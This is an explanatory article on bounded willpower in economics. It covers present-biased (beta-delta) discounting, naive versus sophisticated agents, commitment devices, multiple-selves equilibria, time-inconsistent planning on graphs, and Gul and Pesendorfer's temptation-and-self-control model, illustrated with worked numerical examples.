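# Bounded willpower and the rational planner: models of self-control and what they imply for AI systems that serve long-run goals

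## What bounded willpower is and what a rational planner would do

Economists call decisions whose costs and benefits fall at different times intertemporal choices, such as how much to save, whether to exercise, or when to start a piece of work. For much of the twentieth century, they modelled these decisions with an agent who has one settled set of goals, ranks plans by how well they serve those goals, picks the best and carries it out. This agent, called a rational planner, has no self-control problems. Real people make plans they mean to follow but drop them when the time comes to act, and some spend money to stop themselves from doing so.

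The term "bounded willpower" comes from law and economics. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler (1998) argued in *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* that people depart from the standard economic agent in three ways. They called one of these bounded willpower, meaning that people often take actions they know conflict with their own long-run interests. Most smokers say they would prefer not to smoke, and many pay for a programme or a drug to help them quit. Dieters keep desserts out of the house. Savers join a Christmas Club, an account that releases its money only around the holidays.

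The word "know" in that definition separates bounded willpower from bounded rationality, the limits of human memory and calculation. A leaflet might help a smoker who has never heard that cigarettes cause disease, but a smoker who has read the leaflet, agrees with it and lights up anyway shows bounded willpower. Jolls and colleagues accept that the two can occur together but recommend modelling them separately. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) kept the same division when it surveyed Thaler's work for that year's economics prize.

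Bounded willpower also differs from an ordinary change of mind. A runner who stays at home because she has twisted her ankle has adjusted her plan to new facts. Strotz (1956) excluded such cases in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a person who chooses the best spending plan for some future period and may reconsider it later, and he asked whether she would stick to the plan if all her expectations about her future desires and means came true. He concluded that she generally would not, even though nothing had happened except that time had passed.

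### Why a constant rate makes plans hold

The standard model of a planner is exponential discounting. Write u(t) for the utility (roughly, pleasure minus displeasure) that a person will feel t periods from now. She values a whole course of events at

U = u(0) + δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + ...

where δ, the long-run discount factor, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Each further period of delay multiplies the value of an event by the same δ.

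A line of algebra shows why such a person keeps her plans. Suppose she must choose between a reward worth A on some date and a reward worth B that arrives k periods later. Viewed from n periods before the earlier date, the rewards are worth δⁿA and δⁿ⁺ᵏB. Dividing both by δⁿ leaves A and δᵏB, which don't depend on n, so she ranks the two rewards in the same order a year ahead, a day ahead and on the day itself. Strotz gave the example of someone who decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958. The relative importance of those two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so in 1957 she will confirm the division. Economists call this property dynamic consistency, meaning that what a person now wants to do in a future situation is what she will want to do when she is in it.

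A consistent planner can still be impatient. If her δ is very low, she may spend everything she has by March, as she planned to in January.

Strotz derived a constant discount rate as both necessary and sufficient for a person to keep her plans, while Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, call it sufficient but not necessary. These claims are compatible because Strotz's result concerns discounting that depends on how far away an event is. Weights can also depend on the calendar date. In Strotz's example, a man gives extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that extra weight doesn't change as the date approaches. A person whose discounting follows the calendar will keep her plans however uneven her weights are, because she will agree with those weights on every later day.

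Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, generalized the point by distinguishing three properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if, at a given moment, adding the same delay to two dated rewards never changes their order. They are time-invariant if they depend on how far away the rewards are and not on the calendar date. They are time-consistent if the order of two dated rewards stays the same as the dates draw nearer. Any two of these properties imply the third. Only time consistency has much claim to be a requirement of reason; the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in it and none in stationarity. A constant discount rate is therefore a convenient way to model a planner whose plans don't change as time passes, but lacking one is not in itself irrational.

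### Present bias and the exercise example

To describe people whose plans do not hold, economists most often add a single number to the exponential formula:

U = u(0) + β[δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + ...]

The present-bias parameter, β, is an extra weight on everything that is not immediate. The formula reduces to exponential discounting when β equals 1, and a β below 1 means the person is present-biased. Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its welfare against that of its descendants. Laibson and others later applied it within a single life, which suggests a person in conflict with her later selves, an idea already present in Strotz.

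With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the weights on today, tomorrow and the days after are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and so on. The person is impatient only when choosing between today and a later day, and gives all future days equal weight.

A lower δ cannot explain noticeable impatience over a single day, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show in *Present Bias*. If someone cared 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow, and that rate were constant, the weight on a day one year away would be 0.99 to the power 365, or 0.026. She would then care about 40 times as much about now as about the same date next year, which nobody does. They add that the formula applies to utility, not money, because someone who can freely save and borrow should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, whatever her tastes, and can spend it when she likes.

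An example adapted from Ericson and Laibson shows what β does to a plan. A woman with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can exercise or take a nap. Compared with the nap, exercise costs her 6 units of utility at once and brings 8 units of better health the day after. If she exercises today, the cost counts in full and the benefit at half weight:

−6 + 0.5 × 8 = −6 + 4 = −2

So she naps. Exercise tomorrow looks different, because from today's standpoint both the cost and the benefit lie in the future and β shrinks them equally:

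0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1

She wants to exercise tomorrow, and would give up as much as 1 unit of today's utility for an arrangement that guaranteed it. But when tomorrow arrives, the cost is immediate again, so the sum is −2 and she naps. This happens whenever the cost is smaller than the benefit but larger than β times the benefit, and here 6 lies between 4 and 8.

A woman who is merely impatient, with β = 1 and δ = 0.5, also values exercise today at −6 + 4 = −2, so an observer could not tell the two women apart by what they do today. But she values exercise tomorrow at 0.5 × (−6 + 4) = −1, so she does not go, does not plan to go, and would pay nothing to make herself go.

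The first woman shows a preference reversal. Typically, a person prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one when both are far off, but switches when the smaller one is available immediately. Preferences can also reverse for unpleasant tasks. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people are apt to put the work off. With δ at 1, the formula predicts this reversal for anyone whose β is below seven-eighths.

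That example is a thought experiment, but a real study found the same pattern. Ericson and Laibson report that Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for delivery in a week and then, without warning, let them choose again on the day. Among those who made both choices just after lunch, 26 per cent picked an unhealthy snack in advance and 70 per cent did on the day. Among those who made both choices in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, the figures were 78 and 92 per cent. Hunger plainly matters, but each group was about equally hungry at both choices, so hunger cannot easily explain the shift.

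### Foreseeing one's lapses

The formula doesn't specify what the woman believes about her future self-control. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, represent this belief by a second number, the β she expects to have in future. If the expected β equals her true β, she is sophisticated and predicts her own behaviour correctly. If it equals 1, she is naive and expects to do tomorrow whatever she plans today. If it lies between the two, she is partially naive: she knows she has a self-control problem but underestimates it.

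Commitment means restricting or penalising one's own future options solely to change or ease one's own later choice. Strotz, whose paper opens with Ulysses asking to be bound, named both methods. Only someone who expects to lapse has a reason to seek commitment. A smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet has committed herself in this sense, but a general who burns the bridge behind her army to impress the enemy has not, in Ericson and Laibson's usage. A locked pension account is weak evidence that the saver wants commitment if it also carries a tax advantage.

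In the exercise example, how naive the woman is determines whether she wants a commitment and, if so, what kind. Suppose she can sign up today for a fine that she must pay immediately if she naps tomorrow.

- If she is sophisticated (expected β of 0.5), she foresees that exercise will feel like −2, chooses a fine somewhat above 2, exercises, and never pays it.
- If her expected β is 0.8, she predicts that exercise will be worth −6 + 6.4 = +0.4. She sees no need for a fine, and naps.
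- If her expected β is 0.7, she predicts −6 + 5.6 = −0.4 and concludes that a fine of 1 will be ample. The next day she faces −2 against −1, naps, and pays.

The woman who expects a β of 0.7 understands herself better than the woman who expects 0.8, but she ends up worse off than if no fine had been on offer, so a little self-knowledge can be worse than none.

Ericson and Laibson's survey suggests that people have some foresight, though seldom enough. Wong asked students when it would be ideal to start preparing for a final exam and when they expected to start. On average, they expected to start about two and a half days later than the ideal, and actually started about two days later than they expected. The students seem to have been partially naive, although they may also have overestimated their free time. Augenblick and Rabin used a tedious task and estimated a true β of about 0.8 and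 an expected β close to 1, which is almost complete naivety.

### Inconsistent choices and inconsistent preferences

According to Ericson and Laibson, choosing fruit for next week and chocolate for now does not necessarily mean that a person's preferences conflict over time. They call preferences dynamically consistent if what a person wants for a fully described future situation matches what she wants once she is in it. The full description includes details such as whether she has twisted her ankle and whether a tempting alternative is within reach.

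They propose a test question, which for the woman in the example might be: "Suppose that tomorrow you are free to nap, and nothing you say now binds you. What would you like to do?" If she is present-biased, she answers that she would like to exercise, but tomorrow she will prefer to nap. Another woman might answer that she would rather nap, because resisting a bed right there would be more unpleasant than the exercise is worth, but that she would gladly exercise if somebody took the bed away. She will give the same answer tomorrow. Both women nap when they are free to and both would like to be bound, but only the first woman's preferences change. Binding choices cannot reveal this difference, so economists have to rely on what people say about hypothetical situations or on the model they use to interpret the data.

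A wish for commitment and a conflict of preferences can therefore occur separately, as the following cases from their survey show.

| | Preferences stay the same | Preferences change |
|---|---|---|
| Wants commitment | A person for whom resisting temptation is costly | A present-biased person who foresees at least part of her bias |
| Does not want commitment | A person who discounts delayed rewards because they may never arrive | A fully naive present-biased person |

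Ericson and Laibson call the whole family "present-focused" because the word "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake. The person in the lower left cell has no self-control problem, and her caution is one of several reasons to doubt that measured present bias is always weakness of will.

A reversal observed on a single day also differs from a broken plan. Someone who today prefers $100 now to $105 in a week, and also prefers $105 in five weeks to $100 in four, has not contradicted herself. She breaks a plan only if she switches to the $100 when the four weeks are up. Halevy asked his subjects, first-year students in Vancouver, to choose again later. About half of those whose choices changed over time had shown no reversal on the first day. His rewards were money, and by O'Donoghue and Rabin's argument, choices about money are weak evidence of taste. Some of the students may also have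 been short of cash in the later week. But the distinction between a reversal and a broken plan does not depend on his results.

### What it would mean to model such a person as a rational planner

The claim that people with bounded willpower can be modelled as rational planners may mean only that their choices look like the best way of pursuing some objective. Gary Becker, whom Jolls and colleagues quote as typical of the economic approach, meant something close to this when he described all behaviour as maximising utility from a stable set of preferences. In this sense, the claim is about choices and not the thinking behind them; Halevy remarks that many different mental processes could produce the same choices. The woman who naps today and signs up for tomorrow does not count as a rational planner if her objective must discount the future exponentially and the payoffs are the ones given,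 but she does if each day may have its own objective, or if one lasting objective may include the unpleasantness of resisting a nap. The more freedom the modeller has in choosing the objective, the weaker the claim becomes, and with enough freedom hardly anyone would fail to count.

It may mean instead that the person foresees her lapses and manages them. Strotz saw nothing patently irrational in a man having a "tussle with himself", provided he anticipates it and takes it into account. On this reading, the sophisticated woman with her well-chosen fine is a rational planner working under a constraint, and the naive woman is not, even though each does what seems best to her every day. This is a claim about beliefs, so evidence like Wong's can count against it.

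Or it may mean that one of the conflicting objectives is truly the person's own, so that a plan which serves it serves her. Foresight does not establish this. A woman who arranges to be fined for skipping the gym makes today's wish prevail over tomorrow's, but that does not show why today's should prevail. In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run view, which is what a fully informed person would now wish about her future behaviour. They grant that welfare comparisons are "in principle problematic" when preferences differ from one date to another. A woman may set an alarm at night because she wants to exercise, then turn it off in the morning because she wants to sleep. Both wishes are sincere, and the formula describes each accurately without establishing which is truly her own.

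## The view that a person is a series of selves playing a game

A woman who sets an alarm at night and turns it off in the morning behaves like two people who disagree, and many economists model her that way. They divide a person into a series of selves, one for each period, each of whom controls only what happens in her own period. Each self does what is best according to her own present-biased preferences, given what she expects later selves to do. A plan can fail even though no self is weak-willed, because a later self with different preferences has to carry it out.

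### Binding the later selves or planning around them

One of the two courses Strotz saw for someone who foresees the disagreement is to precommit, as Ulysses did. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) reprints Strotz's list of everyday examples, which includes savings plans with poor rates of return and Strotz's own choice to take his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this lost him interest. Strotz thought joining the army was "perhaps the supreme device open to most people", with marriage as a possible exception.

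If she has no such device, she can use what Strotz called consistent planning, in which she discards every plan that a later self would drop and picks the best of the rest. For example, a man who knows he will finish any cake in the house rules out eating one slice a day and chooses between eating a whole cake tonight and not buying one.

In game theory terms, a consistent plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium: at every point the person might reach, the self in charge does the best she can given the strategies of her later selves. Crawford (2014), in *Now or Later?*, applies this idea only to people with some foresight. A fully naive person instead maximises, wrongly assuming that her later selves will want what she wants now.

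In Phelps and Pollak's original model, the players were successive generations. Each could decide how much capital to leave but not how fast its heirs would spend it. Applying the model to a single person required the strong assumption that she, like a generation with its heirs, can influence her later choices only through what she leaves her future self.

Laibson models what a person's present self leaves to her later selves. She has two accounts that earn the same return. She can spend from the liquid account at once, but money from the illiquid one arrives a period after she asks for it, whether she sells the asset or borrows against it. Laibson compares illiquid assets, such as pensions and houses, to the goose that laid golden eggs, because their owner gains by waiting and loses by trying to take everything today. He excludes contracts that would force tomorrow's self to save from her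 wages, partly because American courts generally refuse to enforce the penalties in such contracts.

Today's self therefore decides how much money to leave within tomorrow's reach. Laibson proved that if life has a known last period and income doesn't swing too widely, the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In it, each self spends all the cash available to her, which the previous self has limited. Present bias doesn't affect how fast she draws down the illiquid account, because the money never arrives before tomorrow and today's self uses only δ to weigh tomorrow against the day after.

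The model predicts that spending will track income even among the well-off, because a person's current self can lock savings away from later selves but cannot do the same with future wages. In one of Laibson's numerical examples, the consumer owns assets worth about three times her income and foresees every change in her pay, yet her spending changes by about 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent change in income. An exponential discounter with that much wealth would keep her spending steady through such changes.

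The model also implies that easy credit can do harm, because a pension no longer restrains a person's spending if she can borrow against it instantly. Laibson suggested that this might help to explain why Americans saved less in the 1980s. The share of families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16 per cent in 1970 to 54 per cent in 1989, but the timing alone does not show that easier credit reduced saving. He also notes that over two-thirds of household assets in 1994 were illiquid, but this is weak evidence for the model too, since people buy houses to live in them.

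### Why foresight helps with costs and hurts with rewards

In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a woman who goes to the cinema every Saturday must skip one of the next four films to write a report for work. The films get better each week, and she would lose 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of utility, respectively, by missing them. Her reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday she picks, so only the utility she loses matters. In this example, β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

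Someone with no present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film.

A naive woman has a report to write and gives next week's losses half the weight of today's. On the first Saturday, writing it would mean missing a film she values at 3. Waiting would mean missing one she values at 5, which feels like 2.5, so she goes to the cinema. She goes again on the second Saturday, when she compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third, when she compares 8 with half of 13. On the fourth she has to write the report, and she misses the film she most wanted to see. Each time she put it off, she sincerely expected to write it later without missing too much.

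A sophisticated woman reasons backwards from the last Saturday. On the third Saturday she would put the report off, because writing it then would mean a loss of 8, while waiting until the fourth would mean a loss that feels like 6.5. So on the second Saturday she knows that if she doesn't write it that day, she will write it on the fourth. That loss also feels like 6.5, so she prefers to write the report immediately and lose 5. On the first Saturday she therefore knows that if she waits, she will write it the following week. That loss feels like 2.5, less than the 3 she would lose by writing it immediately, so she sees the film and writes the report in week 2.

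The second version of the example has rewards instead of costs. The woman has a coupon for one film and cannot afford another, so she can see only one of the four. With no present bias, she waits for the film worth 13. If she is naive, she passes up 3 and then 5, because 13 in the future feels like 6.5, but she takes the 8 on the third Saturday. If she is sophisticated, she uses the coupon on the first Saturday, for the film worth 3. The table shows the comparison she makes each week in both versions.

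| Saturday | Report: cost now against felt cost of waiting | Coupon: reward now against felt reward of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 against 2.5, so she waits | 3 against 2.5, so she goes |
| 2 | 5 against 6.5, so she works | 5 against 4, so she would go |
| 3 | 8 against 6.5, so she would wait | 8 against 6.5, so she would go |
| 4 | She would have to work | She would go |

Foresight makes waiting look worse in both versions, because she no longer believes that she will behave well later. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated person who must do something exactly once never does it later than a naive person with the same β. If the cost is immediate, her pessimism counteracts the delay that present bias encourages. If the reward is immediate, present bias already inclines her to act too soon, and pessimism strengthens that tendency. She sees no point in holding out for 13 if she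 expects to give in at 8, or in holding out for 8 if she expects to give in at 5.

Even a slight bias can cause large losses in this way. Suppose that no single cost or reward can exceed some ceiling X. When costs are immediate, a naive person makes a small mistake every period, and O'Donoghue and Rabin can construct a schedule for any β below 1 on which her losses add up to almost 2X, the maximum possible. A sophisticated person decides to delay only once, knowing how long the delay will last, so her loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. These results reverse when rewards are immediate, so the sophisticated person's loss can approach 2X while the naive person's shrinks to zero as β approaches 1.

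Foresight can also hide the bias from an observer altogether, by making a person act early. Suppose a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if he writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, but he will miss sport worth 3 to him on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. With no present bias he would write it on Saturday. With a β of 0.5 and full foresight he writes it on Friday, because he knows that on Saturday he would put it off until Sunday.

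A sophisticated person can sometimes bind herself without outside help. Suppose three films, shown one a week, are worth 6, 11 and 21 to her. If she has one coupon, the same backward reasoning leads her to use it on the first film. If she has two coupons and must use both, in different weeks, she skips the first film. That leaves two coupons for two weeks, so she cannot miss the best film.

O'Donoghue and Rabin don't expect people always to behave like this. They call some effects of foresight perverse and probably rare, and they suspect that a little uncertainty might stop a person from giving in so early. A woman unsure of her β might also take last week's restraint as a sign that she will show restraint next week. They warn economists to keep track of which predictions come from present bias and which come from the assumption that people foresee it.

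### Longer projects as routes through a graph

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a multi-step project of any structure as a graph. Points are stages of progress, and arrows are actions, each with a cost. The agent is naive. At each point she looks for the route to the goal that seems to have the lowest total cost when she counts the next action's cost in full and multiplies all later costs by β. She takes one step along that route and then recalculates.

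In their first example, β is 0.5 and there are three routes of three steps each:

- Route A costs 16, 2 and 2. The total is 20, which feels like 18 at the start.
- Route B costs 8, 8 and 8. The total is 24, which feels like 16.
- Route C costs 8, 2 and 16. The total is 26, which feels like 17.

She sets out on route B, which has the same first step as route C. After that step, the rest of B feels like 12 and the rest of C feels like 10, so she switches to C. Her total is 26, the highest of any available route.

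She may also abandon a project halfway if the reward comes only at the end and she is free to stop. Suppose two steps cost 1 and 4 and the reward is 7. At the start she halves the later cost and the reward, so the total cost feels like 3 and the reward like 3.5, and she begins. After the first step, the remaining cost of 4 is immediate and exceeds the 3.5 she still assigns to the reward, so she quits without receiving it.

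Removing an option can prevent this. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must complete two small projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and the reward for passing is 16 on the same scale. She leaves both projects to the last week, when the effort of 9 exceeds the reward, which she discounts by half to 8, so she drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes the course. Losing an option could never help a student with a β of 1.

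A naive agent can spend far more effort on a task than necessary. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort today, the effort grows by 20 per cent with each day of delay, and waiting itself takes no effort. With a β of 0.8, doing the task tomorrow always seems to take 0.96 times as much effort as doing it today, so she puts it off every day. If the deadline is thirty days away, she ends up spending about 237 units. More generally, after n delays the ratio of her effort to the minimum can reach μⁿ, where μ is any number below 1/β.

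Kleinberg and Oren proved that any large graph whose excess cost is exponential in the number of stages must contain a large version of this pattern, a long chain of stages that all connect to a common point. They conjectured that no other pattern was worse, and Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) confirmed this in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* by proving a tight limit on excess cost in graphs without the pattern. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020), in a short survey of later work, reports that when the degree of bias follows a probability distribution, the worst case may be exponential or constant, depending on the distribution.

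The worst case is much better for a sophisticated agent who must reach the goal. Her total cost is at most 1/β times that of the lowest-cost route, or 1.25 times when β is 0.8. The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose the limit holds at every stage she could reach next. If she takes the first step of the lowest-cost route, her later costs will total at most 1/β times the cost of the rest of that route. She multiplies those later costs by β, so they feel no greater than the true cost of the rest of the route. That option therefore feels no more costly than the lowest-cost route really is. She chooses whatever feels least costly, so the same is true of her choice. Because she never discounts a cost by more than the factor β, the true cost of her choice is at most 1/β times what it feels like, and so at most 1/β times the cost of the lowest-cost route. There is no such guarantee for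 rewards, as the example of the woman with the cinema coupon shows.

Someone who understands an agent's bias can redesign the graph to steer him. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, ask how few arrows a supervisor must delete or add so that a naive agent reaches the goal through certain essential steps. In their example, Alice wants Bob, an engineer with a β of 0.5, to evaluate a document-analysis program properly before he releases it. She offers him a reward of 36, which feels like 18. The thorough route has three steps of 10 and feels like 20, so he takes a shortcut that skips the evaluation. If Alice removes the shortcut, he takes another route that also skips it, with steps of 10, 8 and 8, because that route feels like 18, no more than the reward.

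Alice solves the problem by also adding a link of cost 1 from the first stage of that route to the thorough one. Bob sets out intending to skip the evaluation. After one step, the rest of his intended route feels like 12 and the detour through the evaluation feels like 11, so he changes his mind and does everything Alice wanted. His total cost is 31, which is 1 more than the thorough route he would have turned down. The redesign depends on his naivety, because if he had foreseen the switch, the job would have felt like 20.5 and he would have declined it.

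At each step, Bob only has to find a route that appears to have the lowest cost, which is easy to compute. Alice's problem, finding the smallest set of changes, is much harder. Belova and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time as the problem gets larger. It is NP-hard even when the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it departs from a simple tree, is only 2. The problem becomes manageable if the graph is tree-like and the possible routes to the goal have few distinct total costs.

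### Whether rational selves make a rational person

The selves' separate choices may not add up to a plan that any of them wants. When the woman has a report to write, the sophisticated outcome happens to be the one her first self would most like, which is working in week 2. When she has a coupon, the outcome suits none of her selves. Her first self gets 3, though waiting for the best film would have felt like 6.5, and each later self would rather have that film than a used coupon. All four selves would agree to wait, but they have no way to enforce the agreement.

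O'Donoghue and Rabin give a harsher example, again with a β of 0.5. A person must act once in one of three periods. Acting in period 1 brings nothing and has a later cost of 1. Acting in period 2 brings 5 at once and has a later cost of 8. Acting in period 3 brings 1 and has no cost. Her period-2 self would act rather than wait, since 5 minus half of 8 is 1, while waiting is worth only half of 1. Her period-1 self foresees this and acts immediately, because acting now feels like a loss of 0.5 and acting in period 2 feels like a loss of 1.5. She ends up with a net loss of 1, although waiting until period 3 would have brought a gain of 1.

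No one with time-consistent preferences would make that choice, however steeply she discounted the future, so this person as a whole cannot be a planner with one lasting objective defined over these payoffs. But she meets the weaker standard of foreseeing her lapses and managing them as well as she can. She reasons correctly, and a single binding promise would fix the outcome.

### Many possible equilibria

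Backward induction needs a last period, but the consumer in Krusell and Smith's *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (2002) lives forever. She faces no uncertainty, forecasts her own behaviour correctly and divides her resources each period between spending and saving. Krusell and Smith let saving depend only on current wealth, so that no self could reward or punish another for past conduct, and still found a continuum of equilibria. In an earlier version of the work, they concluded that two identical people in the same situation might make different decisions.

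In their equilibria, wealth rises in steps towards a final level, and each self expects her successors to climb one step at a time. Today's self has no reason to save slightly more than the next step requires, because tomorrow's self would spend the surplus. If she saves slightly less, tomorrow's self falls short of the step and saves a whole step less. Krusell and Smith set the heights of the steps so that tomorrow's self is indifferent between the two amounts. Today's self prefers the larger one, because she compares tomorrow with the day after using δ alone and so puts more value on tomorrow's saving. She therefore saves enough to reach the next step, since falling even slightly short would make tomorrow's self save much less.

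Many different staircases can be equilibria in this way, and they lead to different levels of wealth. The construction works when the gross return on saving lies between 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ). With a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.98, this covers interest rates from about 2.6 to 27.6 per cent a period. The range shrinks to a single point as β approaches 1, because the disagreement between the selves disappears.

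This is a serious difficulty for a theory of behaviour, because the theory can allow one woman to save a great deal and her twin to save little without any difference in their tastes, incomes or foresight. The theory also does not explain how all of a person's selves come to expect the same staircase.

Defenders of the approach have ways to reduce the number of possible equilibria. Laibson treated an endless life as the limit of longer and longer finite ones, each with a single equilibrium. Harris and Laibson (2012), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, used a continuous-time model in which the present lasts for a random interval before a new self takes over, and they let the average length of that interval shrink to zero. They proved that if asset returns are at all random, there is exactly one equilibrium in which every self follows the same rule based on current wealth. As the randomness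 in returns shrinks to zero, that equilibrium approaches one equilibrium of the game without it, which they select as the prediction. Cao and Werning (2016), in *Dynamic Savings Choices with Disagreements*, also use continuous time to describe precisely the equilibria when decision-makers rotate in and out of power, with hyperbolic discounting as a special case.

Some randomness in returns is a reasonable assumption because real investments are risky. An infinitely brief present is a stronger assumption, and Ericson and Laibson list how soon "now" is as an open question. The reply therefore restores a single prediction when temptation is instantaneous, but does not show that the same holds when the present lasts a day or a week.

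Harris and Laibson's proof also shows that each level of wealth has the same long-run value to their series of selves as it has to a single rational planner whose preferences are consistent over time. This planner has the same long-run discount rate as the selves, but her utility depends on her wealth as well as her spending. Because she and the selves follow different spending rules, an economist can use her to calculate how well the selves will do, but not to predict what they will spend. Harris and Laibson regard her as a mathematical tool with no psychological relevance.

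## The view that one consistent agent pays to resist temptation

In the series-of-selves model, a person restricts her options only to change what a later self will do. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives another reason for wanting commitment, describing a person whose preferences never change but who finds it unpleasant to resist temptation. She may pay to remove an option even when she expects to turn it down, like the woman who would gladly exercise if somebody took the bed away.

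### From actions to menus

Economists usually describe a person by how she ranks the things she might do or consume. That ranking cannot reveal temptation, because ordering a vegetarian dish looks the same whether or not she had to resist a hamburger. Gul and Pesendorfer instead studied how she ranks menus, the sets of options from which she will choose later. They took the method from Kreps, who used it in 1979 to study people who like to keep their options open.

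In their example, a woman picks a restaurant in the morning, when she isn't hungry, and a meal at lunchtime, when she craves a hamburger. Write x for the vegetarian dish and y for the burger. One restaurant serves only the dish, {x}, another only the burger, {y}, and another serves both, {x, y}. In the morning she prefers {x} to {y}. How she ranks {x, y} shows what she expects to happen at lunchtime:

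- If she likes {x, y} as much as {x}, the burger does not tempt her.
- If she likes {x, y} no more than {y}, she expects to eat the burger.
- If she ranks {x, y} strictly between them, she expects to eat the dish but to find the burger hard to resist.

Gul and Pesendorfer reserve the term "self-control" for the last pattern, in which the person resists temptation at lunchtime. Many economists use the term for commitment, which happens in the morning.

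### The four axioms

The options on a menu may be gambles as well as certain meals. Write A ≽ B if the woman likes menu A at least as much as menu B, A ≻ B if she strictly prefers A, and A ∪ B for the menu that combines the two. The mixture αA + (1 − α)C contains every gamble that gives an option from A with probability α and an option from C otherwise. Gul and Pesendorfer assume four things about her ranking:

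- **Order.** She can compare any two menus, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Continuity.** For any menu A, the sets {B : B ≽ A} and {B : A ≽ B} are closed, so a tiny change to a menu never makes its value jump.
- **Independence.** If A ≻ B and 0 < α < 1, then αA + (1 − α)C ≻ αB + (1 − α)C.
- **Set Betweenness.** If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

Order, Continuity and Independence extend the usual axioms for choice under risk. Independence is a stronger assumption here. The chance of facing C must not affect how she compares A with B, and she must not care whether that chance is settled before or after she chooses her meal.

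Set Betweenness is the axiom about temptation. A person who is never tempted judges a menu by its best item, so if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, adding B's items to A makes no difference to her. Under Set Betweenness, adding them can make the menu worse for her, but the combined menu is never worse than B alone.

The axiom follows from a simple account of temptation, in which an option she doesn't choose can never make her better off, and only the most tempting option on the menu can make her worse off. Suppose she would choose x from A ∪ B but y tempts her most, and that x comes from A and y from B. Choosing x from A alone would be at least as good, because no option in A is more tempting than y. So A ≽ A ∪ B. Whatever she would choose from B is also available in A ∪ B, where y is still the greatest temptation. So A ∪ B ≽ B. If x and y come from the same menu, the combined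 menu is as good as that one.

### What the axioms imply

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a person's ranking of menus satisfies the four axioms if and only if she values each menu by a formula of this kind:

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima are taken over the options in A. The commitment ranking, u, is how she ranks options when she chooses in advance, without temptation. The temptation ranking, v, measures how strongly each available option pulls her. Both rankings value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. The formula equals u(x) for the option x she chooses, minus a cost of self-control, which is the highest v on the menu minus v(x). She therefore chooses the option with the highest u + v.

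Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the burger has u = 4 and v = 3. The sum of u and v is 10 for the dish and 7 for the burger, so she eats the dish. Resisting the burger lowers her utility by 3, so the menu with both is worth 7 to her, which is between the 10 she would get from a menu with only the dish and the 4 from one with only the burger. She would give up to 3 units of utility to go to the vegetarian restaurant instead, even though she would eat the same meal at either place.

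If the burger's v rises to 8, the sums are 10 and 12, so she eats the burger. Her cost of self-control is zero because she has chosen the most tempting item, and the menu is now worth 4. She switches when v reaches 6, because the cost of self-control then equals what she would lose by giving in.

Her preferences stay the same all day, even when she gives in. When the burger's v is 8 and both meals are in front of her, eating the dish is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and eating the burger is worth 4, whether she judges in the morning or at lunchtime. In the morning, she wishes the burger would not be there.

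An economist can work out both rankings from her choices among menus. The value of the menu {x} gives u(x) directly. To find v, the economist takes a menu on which she resists something and slightly alters what she resists. For example, suppose the burger, with v = 3, becomes a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a burger and a 10 per cent chance of cake. She still eats the dish, so any change in the menu's value comes from temptation alone. If the value falls from 7 to 6.8, the cake must be 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 units more tempting than the burger. In general, if she chooses a and resists b, then

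v(x) − v(b) = [U({a, b}) − U({a, (1 − ε)b + εx})] / ε

for a small probability ε. This method measures temptation in the same units as u, but it works only for someone who sometimes resists. If she always gives in, her choices show which options tempt her more but not how large the temptation is compared with u.

Strictly speaking, the theorem covers only her choice of menu in the morning. To derive her choice of meal at lunchtime, Gul and Pesendorfer assume that she also ranks pairs made up of a menu and a meal chosen from it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that no choice could reveal how she ranks two meals she would reject from the same menu. Gul and Pesendorfer concede this, which is why they state their main theorems in terms of menus.

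### When temptation always wins

If every v is multiplied by an ever larger number, resisting eventually becomes too costly to attempt. In the limit, which Gul and Pesendorfer call overwhelming temptation, the woman always takes the most tempting option and the menu is worth whatever u that option has:

U(A) = max u(x), subject to v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in A

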